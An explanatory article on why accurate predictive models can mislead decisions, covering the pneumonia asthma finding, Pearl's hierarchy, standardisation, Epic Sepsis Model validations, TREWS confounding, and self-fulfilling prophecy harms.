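# Validating world models that answer intervention and counterfactual questions

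## Prediction, intervention and counterfactual: the pneumonia study that shows the difference

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of something will change, such as a patient's condition over the next few days, the traffic around a car, or the objects on a robot's workbench. Developers train these models on records of what happened and usually judge them by how well they predict further records of the same kind. But people often want such a model to help them choose an action, such as which drug to give or when to brake, and then they need to know what would happen if they took it. A model can predict new records accurately and still be wrong about the effect of an action. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, explains why this happens and what extra knowledge is needed to predict those effects correctly. A pneumonia study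 from the 1990s illustrates nearly all of the field's vocabulary.

### Who could safely stay at home

In 1987 pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States and over 3 billion dollars in costs. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to find as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and people with mild cases are usually more comfortable. They set out to predict each patient's chance of dying, using findings from the start of the hospital stay, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients.

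The data covered 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 states, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood chemistry, chest X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma. Cooper and colleagues fitted eight kinds of model to a random 70% of the records and tested them on the remaining 4,352 patients. Fewer than 1.5% of the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest died, compared with 11% of the whole test set.

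Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) revisited the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They scored models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted findings, reached 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02. Although the neural networks were still the project's most accurate models, the project team decided not to use them on patients.

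The reason was a rule about asthma that one of the other methods, which produced readable if-then rules, learned from one dataset. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, though any doctor would find it backwards. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana gave a slightly different account in a 2024 interview in the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, in which people with asthma also sought care as soon as they noticed symptoms. In both accounts, the care caused the low death rate. A tool that treated the low death rate as a sign of low need for care would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

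### Why the test set could not catch it

The 4,352 test patients were drawn at random from the same hospitals and months as the training patients. Their doctors also sent asthmatics to intensive care, and those asthmatics also survived more often than average. The asthma rule was therefore correct on the test records. A model that rated asthmatics as high-risk would, if anything, have scored worse.

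AUC measures only discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients by risk. The other standard check, calibration, compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should die. Calibration would also have missed the fault, because the observed frequencies already included the effect of intensive care. External validation, which tests the finished model on patients from a different place or time than its training data, would have exposed the fault only if the new hospital treated asthmatics differently, for example by not rushing them to intensive care.

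The project therefore validated a forecast of death under the care that hospitals were already giving. It did not test the forecast the decision depended on, the risk of death at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this. They wrote that using their predictions to choose between hospital and home requires assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That may well be true for a healthy thirty-year-old, but it was false for an asthmatic, and none of the study's scores measured whether it held.

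### A readable model, and what editing it does

The project went ahead only with models that people could read. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or to a positive number. The neural network had no such weight to edit. Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network certainly had too, and they mention ways of repairing it, such as retraining without the asthma variable. They were worried about what else the network might have learned, because nobody could look inside and check. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive care, and the network would then have recommended sending them home.

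In 2015, Caruana and colleagues presented a model that was readable without losing accuracy. In this generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, the predicted log-odds of death are the sum of one curve for each finding and a few terms for pairs of findings, and a doctor can inspect every curve. On the original split of the 14,199 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too.

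That is useful because it makes a hidden fault visible, but only to a reader who already knows that asthma is dangerous. A reader would miss a false pattern that looked plausible.

Editing the asthma term is also only a partial repair. If a doctor sets the term to zero, the model gives an asthmatic the same risk under hospital care as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. Caruana and colleagues built the model so that deleting a term leaves its average prediction equal to the observed death rate, but that is the death rate among inpatients. The edit does not estimate an asthmatic's risk at home. If the doctor instead redraws the curve so that asthma raises the risk, the direction is right, but the size of the increase comes from the doctor's judgment. The model's other curves, such as those for age and blood pressure, still describe patients receiving hospital care. The edited model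 is therefore safer than the original but predicts the wrong quantity for deciding whom to send home.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The most widely used way to draw these distinctions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels.

The lowest level is association, which concerns how seeing one thing changes what we should expect of another. Its notation is the ordinary conditional probability *P(y | x)*, the probability of outcome *y* among cases where we observe *x*. Doctors use association when they judge from a symptom how likely a disease is, and "how often do asthmatics with pneumonia die?" is a question at this level.

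The next kind of question is about intervention, or what happens if someone does *x*. Pearl writes this as *P(y | do(x))*, where *do(x)* means that someone sets *x* rather than leaving it to its usual causes. His example is a shop that wants to know what happens if it doubles a price. Past sales at the doubled price are not enough to answer this, because the price may have been high then for reasons that also affected demand. "What would the death rate be if we treated these patients at home?" is also an intervention question.

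The top level is the counterfactual, which concerns a case that has already happened. For example, given that this patient went home and died, would she have lived in hospital? Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example of how it differs from intervention. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You say heads and lose. Heads and tails were equally likely to win, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you the money.

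Information from a lower level does not, by itself, answer questions at a higher one. Pearl states that no amount of passive observation yields an interventional probability. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this claim, proving that for almost all systems of causal mechanisms, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", data at one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. More pneumonia records of the same kind would therefore not have helped. Knowledge from outside the data about how the system works can make higher-level questions answerable, and most of causal inference consists of specifying exactly what knowledge is needed.

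### The quantity a decision needs

A second notation, potential outcomes, makes the missing quantity easier to see. Let *A* be the action, with 1 for treatment and 0 for none, and let *Y* be the outcome, with 1 for death. Every patient has two potential outcomes: *Y(1)*, what would happen with treatment, and *Y(0)*, what would happen without it. The effect on that patient is *Y(1) − Y(0)*. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the difference for a single person. Researchers therefore try to estimate averages, such as the average causal effect *E(Y(1) − Y(0))* over a whole population, or the same average among patients with particular characteristics. A doctor deciding whether to treat one kind of patient would want the second average.

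A study's estimand is the exact quantity it aims to estimate. A complete definition specifies the population, the actions being compared, the outcome and the time span. Leaving any of these vague can reverse the conclusion. The textbook *Causal Inference: What If* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two investigators analyse the same trial of antibiotics for plague in elderly people. One finds that the drugs cut mortality by 95%, and the other finds no effect. Both are right, because the first looked at deaths within one year and the second at deaths within a hundred years.

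The useful estimand for the pneumonia project would have been roughly the difference in the risk of death within 60 days between treatment at home and treatment in hospital, among adults who arrive with pneumonia and a given set of findings. The models estimated the risk of dying in hospital within 60 days for patients whom doctors had admitted, so they covered only one of the two treatments. The outcome also differs, because Cooper and colleagues counted every discharged patient as alive, whatever happened afterwards.

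### When past records can stand in for an experiment

A randomised trial estimates the interventional quantity directly, because it assigns treatment at random, regardless of the patient's prognosis. Records of ordinary care can also provide an estimate if three conditions hold. Hernán and Robins describe these conditions as "often heroic", and the pneumonia data show why.

Consistency means that the outcome we observe in someone who received an action is that person's potential outcome under that action, so if *A = a*, then *Y = Y(a)*. It fails when one label covers several different treatments. "Hospital care" in the pneumonia records meant an ordinary ward for some patients and intensive care for others, and asthmatics were much more likely than other patients to get intensive care. "Treatment at home" would be just as ambiguous, since it could mean daily visits from a nurse or a bottle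 of pills.

The next condition is no unmeasured confounding, which Hernán and Robins call conditional exchangeability. Confounding is the distortion that arises when whatever led to an action also affects the outcome. Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, so the treated can do worse than the untreated even when the treatment is good. If the records contain all the factors, *L*, that affected both the choice and the outcome, then among patients with the same *L* the choice is as good as random. The data cannot confirm that this condition holds, because checking it would require knowing how the treated patients would have fared without treatment, which nobody observed. Hernán and Robins give the example of surgeons who, unknown to the investigators, prefer to give donor hearts to non-smokers. Collecting data on smoking would let the investigators adjust for it, but other unmeasured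 confounders could remain.

Positivity, also called overlap, requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each action. Analysts can look for violations by counting how many patients of each kind received each action. Caruana's example in the interview is a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. Its records cannot be used to learn what happens to such patients without aspirin. The pneumonia database was an extreme case because all 14,199 people in it, asthmatic or not, were inpatients. Positivity therefore failed for all of them in the comparison that mattered, hospital versus home treatment.

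### Standardisation, with invented numbers

Where the three conditions hold, a short formula converts observed frequencies into the answer to an interventional question. Epidemiologists call it standardisation, and used a version of it as early as the 1840s:

*E(Y(a)) = Σₗ E(Y | A = a, L = l) × P(L = l)*

The formula takes the death rate among people who received action *a* within each group *l*, then averages those rates using each group's share of the *whole* population. The proof has three steps. First, the average of *Y(a)* over everybody equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. This is arithmetic and needs none of the three conditions. Second, within a group, no unmeasured confounding lets us replace the average of *Y(a)* over all members with the average over those who received *a*, and positivity guarantees that there are some. Third, by consistency, *Y(a)*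 for those people is the *Y* in the records. Pearl's formula, *P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)*, is the same calculation.

The raw comparison averages the same death rates but weights each group by its share of the patients who received *a*, *P(L = l | A = a)*. When doctors treat mostly severe patients, the death rate among the treated mostly reflects the death rate among severe patients.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, half with mild disease and half with severe, and doctors give a treatment mainly to those with severe disease.

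| Invented data | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Overall, 25% of treated patients died and 18% of untreated ones, so the treatment looks harmful. Within each group it plainly helps. Standardisation gives each group its weight of one half:

- If everyone were treated: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.
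- If no one were treated: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

If severity was the only factor that affected both treatment and outcome, treating everybody in this population of 1,000 would result in 125 fewer deaths than treating nobody.

If the severity column is deleted, a model can use only whether a patient received the treatment, so it will predict 25% for the treated and 18% for the untreated. These predictions are perfectly calibrated on new patients from the same hospital, but a doctor who picks the option with the lower percentage will withhold a treatment that works. In practice, the hierarchy theorem means that, without the severity column, these percentages are compatible with a treatment that helps, harms or does nothing. Data on ten million more patients would make the percentages more precise but would not show which effect the treatment has.

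Positivity fails if the hospital treats all of its severe patients. There are then no untreated severe patients from whom to estimate the 50% in the table, which the formula uses. Software will often produce an estimate anyway by extrapolating from the mild patients.

The table also shows why counterfactual questions are harder still. Suppose a flawless randomised trial confirmed that 30% of severe patients die with treatment and 50% die without it. The treatment could be saving 20 patients in every hundred and harming none, or it could be saving 50 who would otherwise have died and killing 30 who would otherwise have lived. Both would produce exactly the same trial results. Wang and colleagues make the general point that questions of this kind depend on how a person's two potential outcomes are related, which even a randomised experiment does not reveal. The difference may not matter much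 for choosing a policy, since the death rates are the same, but it matters a great deal to a court, or to anyone else who wants to know what would have happened in a particular past case.

### Why an action input is not enough

The pneumonia models had no input for the place of treatment, so nobody could even put the question about home care to them. An action-conditioned model does have such an input: it takes a proposed action along with the current state, and predicts what follows. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, treat this as part of what makes something a world model at all. They also require that the model can run forward over many steps and that somebody uses its predictions for decisions. In their notation the model approximates

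*p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)*

where *s* is the state, *o* what the system observes, *r* a reward and *a* the action. By this stricter definition the pneumonia models were plain predictors.

The survey presents action-conditioning as what enables "what if" reasoning. An action-conditioned model can be asked "what if" questions, but the formula uses ordinary conditioning on the action, not the *do* operator. If the training data are records of other people's choices, the model learns what tended to follow when those people chose that action for their own reasons. If the invented hospital's model has treatment as an input but not severity, it is action-conditioned and predicts outcomes accurately, but it is wrong about the treatment's effect.

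How serious confounding is depends on who chose the actions in the training data. When a robot chooses its movements from its own camera images, the record includes everything it based those choices on, so confounding is a minor worry, although the robot may never have tried some movements. Doctors and human drivers also act on information that the data doesn't record, such as a patient's colour or a pedestrian's glance, so confounding is a greater worry in their data.

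Recent clinical papers describe the same gap. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses the example of QRISK, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke and helps British doctors decide about statins. A patient making that decision wants to know their risk with statins, with a healthier life and with no change, but QRISK was not built to provide those estimates. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) covers models that forecast the whole course of a disease. It warns that they can be excellent at prognosis under the care patients actually received and still fail as guides to treatment, and it calls reading such forecasts as treatment effects "semantic overreach". *Medical world models* (2026) is more hopeful about simulating a patient's future under alternative treatments, but acknowledges that a risk score alone does not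 fully answer the intervention question.

### Tests that would have found the fault

For Cooper and colleagues, the ideal evidence was a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they ruled it out as unethical because some very sick people would have ended up at home. They planned instead to use another study's records, which covered both inpatients and outpatients, and to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment. This would have fixed the lack of positivity, at least for the kinds of patient whom doctors sometimes sent home. It would also have introduced confounding, because doctors send home the people who look well, so the analysis would have needed a method such as standardisation.

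They also proposed randomising the doctors, some with access to the prediction tool and some without, and then comparing deaths and serious illness among their patients. This is the strongest of the feasible designs, but it has a different estimand, the effect of giving doctors the tool. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) explains why the two estimands can differ. Clinicians may follow a recommendation or modify it, and the treatment they intend may not take place, so the same model with the same threshold can lead to different outcomes in different hospitals. In a pneumonia trial, sensible doctors might have ignored the tool whenever it recommended sending a patient with asthma home. The trial would then have found the tool safe as those doctors used it, but the error would have remained, and doctors at another hospital might have followed it.

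A much easier check would have needed no new patients. Before trusting the model's list of people to treat at home, the team could have counted how many patients of each listed kind in the database had ever been treated at home. The count would have been zero for every kind of patient, so it would not have singled out asthma.

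## The Epic Sepsis Model: a hospital alert adopted before outside testing

Unlike the pneumonia models, which were never used in patient care, the Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of American hospitals before researchers outside Epic had adequately tested it.

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three people who die in US hospitals have it. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early die less often, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Its sepsis model runs inside that software. Epic built the first version, a form of logistic regression, from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.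 About every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, medication and procedures. Staff get an alert when the score crosses a threshold set by the hospital.

The model's inputs include treatments that doctors have already ordered but not proposed ones, so it cannot predict what would happen if a patient got antibiotics now. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

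### The 2021 validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the model on patients at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system that had supplied none of the model's training data. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, and its calibration was also poor.

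At a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It flagged 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they had ignored every repeat alert. About 5% of patients who were never flagged had sepsis, so an alert carried only a little information.

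Most of the correct alerts were also no help to the doctors. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 660 got antibiotics in good time anyway. That leaves 183 whom the model caught and clinicians had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations. (News coverage sometimes described the 183 as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. They are 7% of all the patients with sepsis.)

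Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the study used a hypothetical threshold, low enough to suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. It said attending doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold and see fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. It could not have raised the AUC, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds.

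Epic also cited the 183 patients in the model's favor, arguing that in real-time use it would probably have identified 183 people who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair reading of the count, but a retrospective comparison of scores with diagnoses cannot show whether an alert would have got those people treated sooner or kept any of them alive, which is an interventional question.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

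Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each group defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, together with a second definition that required signs of inflammation and organ failure as well as a diagnostic code. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two groups had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. But he thought billing codes were too imprecise, and pointed out that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

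The two groups were using one name for different estimands. This is a general problem with sepsis models. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi, for example, found that the accuracy and lead time of a locally trained model varied considerably with the definition they applied.

The model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An external validation therefore measures one model in one place with one definition of the outcome. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, Epic tells customers that predictive models need local analysis and tuning, and it supplies a tool for this. That is good advice, but it also means a hospital could not rely on the AUC in the developer's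 information sheet.

### A score that echoes the doctors

Suppose a doctor thinks at 2:00 that a patient looks septic and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:15 the software recalculates the patient's score, which rises partly because antibiotics are among its inputs, and issues an alert. At 3:00 the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The usual validation method would count the alert as a correct warning, 45 minutes early, even though the doctor had already ordered the antibiotics.

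Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information that already reflects the answer. In the pneumonia data, good care had distorted the outcome by lowering the death rate of asthmatics, whereas the Epic model's predictors included clinicians' decisions.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for the first version of the model. For 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they checked when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the septic cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times on the same patients, with an earlier cutoff for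 its predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. Its AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The positive predictive value was 5%, and 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, so at that stage an alert barely changed the probability that a patient had sepsis.

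Leakage probably explains only part of the decline. Scores from earlier in a stay are based on less information, which would hurt any model. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so a good part of the decline came from having to predict earlier. The rest is a rough measure of how far Epic's model relied on what clinicians had already decided. Results for different types of order also suggest this reliance. Cutting off predictions at the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC of Epic's model to 0.53, whereas cutting them off at the first order for fluids barely changed it.

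The records already included order times, so anyone with access to them and the scores could have run this test before the model went live.

### The revised model

All these figures describe the original model. In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

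In the largest outside test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. When they repeated the timing test, counting only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, version 2's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the septic patients it caught, its typical lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. On this evidence, version 2 predicts sepsis, often early enough for someone to act.

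False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan, which took part again, had the lowest figure, 13%, barely above its 2021 figure of 12%. Its specificity was still 83%, but the model caught 60% of cases, up from 33%. The comparison is loose because the definition of sepsis had changed in between. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, which is a strong argument against copying another hospital's settings.

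Wong, Currey and colleagues discuss two features of the study that may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counted as not having it. These are the patients who most need an alert. Doctors also saw the alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt them to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert count as correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the switch and the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts.

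*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by evaluating version 2 at three hospitals around Boston where its scores were hidden from staff. Over 31,951 hospitalisations, the AUC was 0.86, in line with the four-site study, although these hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients.

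The AUC of 0.86 is based on one score per hospitalisation. For septic patients, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. Clinicians can't choose a score this way because they don't yet know whether or when sepsis will begin. So Tuttle and colleagues also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. When they simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

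Wong, Currey and colleagues had made a similar calculation and found higher AUCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local tuning and the details of the method may each explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, the hourly figures better reflect what nurses would experience than the 0.86 does.

### Whether alerts help patients

A hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert wants to know if it will reduce deaths or lasting harm. As with the pneumonia tool, that depends on how staff respond as well as on the model's accuracy, and false alarms take up staff time and attention. According to the 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts looked at clinical outcomes as well as accuracy.

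The best evidence on how sepsis alerts affect deaths comes from a trial of an alert that used no machine learning. SCREEN, which ran on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021, used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a checklist of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Two of the three signs set off an alert. At first, the software ran on every ward without showing its alerts. Then, in a stepped-wedge design, the alerts became visible on five more wards every two months, in random order, until all 45 had them. For most of the trial, some wards had visible alerts while others did not, so the analysis can separate the effect of the alerts from changes that affected all wards. This was especially important because the trial ran through the Covid-19 pandemic.

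Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible. This was the combined effect of the alerts and the training and procedures that accompanied them. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the wards had trained their clinicians beforehand, and the alert went to both the nurse and the doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it and document their response.

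Trials of other alerts have mostly measured how fast patients got treatment. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers two from emergency departments. In one, with 598 septic patients, a warning flag in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in that group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert with an AUC of 0.93 raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, presumably because the staff were already quick.

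A crude checklist reduced deaths on the Saudi wards, while a very accurate model in Thailand had little delay left to remove. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that version 2 of Epic's model is a better predictor than the checklist, but that does not mean it would save more lives.

The evidence for the Epic model itself is thinner and mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics when a hospital used version 1. In response to their study, a company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patient outcomes. In a single-centre before-and-after comparison, mortality among high-scoring patients who had not yet had suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% once the model was in use, but anything else that changed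 at the hospital over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

### Prompt answers and late ones

The most widely cited evidence that a machine-learning alert saves lives comes from a Johns Hopkins University study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals. The study compared 6,877 septic patients, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them and did not for the other 2,657. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents this as evidence that such an alert can meaningfully improve outcomes.

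The comparison is open to confounding because nobody randomly assigned which alerts were answered promptly and which were answered late. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and start treatment at once, and would have treated the patient just as early without the alert. A late answer may be due to an overcrowded department or a patient's confusing symptoms, either of which could worsen the outcome by itself.

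Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, used imaginary alerts to show how strong this effect could be. In records from two health systems, they assigned each emergency patient an alert at a random time. They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above a low cut-off into a "prompt" group, and everyone else into a "late" group. The imaginary alerts could not have helped anybody, yet in one system 3.3% of the prompt group died, compared with 6.4% of the late group. The gap disappeared once they adjusted for whether a lactate result was available, a sign that doctors were already investigating the patient.

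Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied for the TREWS team in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'* that real doctors do not respond to alerts in this way. In their data, staff had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 74% of the promptly answered patients and 65% of the others, a much smaller difference than the coin-flip exercise assumed. For blood cultures, the figures were 70% and 51%. Also adjusting for these orders and for how busy the unit was reduced the difference in mortality from 3.3 percentage points to 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5). Both sides had commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the start-up Healcisio, and Saria is affiliated with the company Bayesian Health.

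The reply rebuts the claim that the whole result was an artefact of lactate testing. But the orders are only indirect signs of a doctor's suspicion, which Adams and colleagues concede nobody can measure directly, and adjusting for those signs made the estimate smaller. Even a perfectly adjusted estimate would measure only the effect of answering an alert quickly rather than slowly, among patients who all had alerts. A hospital thinking of buying the system can decide only whether to have alerts at all, and the comparison leaves out any harm that false alarms do to everyone else.

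Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure version 2's effect on deaths, and they call for research that does. They would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. The hospitals could have kept the alerts on during a stepped-wedge trial, in which each hospital moved its wards from version 1 to version 2 a few at a time, in random order, and compared deaths. That would show whether version 2 is better for patients than version 1, but not whether either is better than no alert.

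## An accurate prediction that harms the patients it flags

When doctors act on a model's scores, they change the outcomes later used to check those scores. This may have made the Epic model's accuracy figures slightly too high, but the effect can be much worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works, and that its AUC can rise because the patients who go without the treatment die sooner.

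### Rationing radiotherapy

In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem worth bearing. Researchers use the centre's past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy.

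But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre is now treating the patients who gain little from it and turning away those who would have gained most. The patients it turns away die even sooner than before, which makes them easier to tell apart from the others and improves the model's discrimination.

Doctors do sometimes reason like this. One purpose of the Manchester score, used in small cell lung cancer, is to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

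This invented example has two groups of 100 patients each. In the past, doctors treated everyone, and the model learned the resulting survival rates.

| Invented data | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B | 60% | 55% | 60% |

When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of survivors who had the higher score) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who had the lower score).

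- **Before launch:** 40 patients in group A and 60 in group B survive. Group B has 60 of the 100 survivors and group A has 60 of the 100 deaths, so the AUC is (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60.
- **After launch:** doctors withhold treatment from group A, where only 10 patients now survive and 90 die. Group B has 60 of the 70 survivors (86%) and group A has 90 of the 130 deaths (69%), so the AUC is (0.857 + 0.692) / 2 = 0.77.

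Thirty more people have died, yet the AUC has risen from poor to respectable. If the centre could treat only 100 people, it should have treated group A. Then 95 patients would have survived instead of 70, but the AUC would have been only 0.58. Choosing between the two rules by AUC would therefore have led to 25 more deaths.

### When the AUC rises

The formal version has a feature *x* with two values (such as slow or fast growth), a treatment that each patient either gets or doesn't, and an outcome *Y* that is 0 or 1. The old policy, *π₀*, treated everybody or nobody. Under the new policy, *π_f*, doctors treat patients whose predicted probability *f(x)* is above a threshold, so they treat only one of the two groups. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC after launch is at least as high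 as before, and harmful if either group's outcomes get worse.

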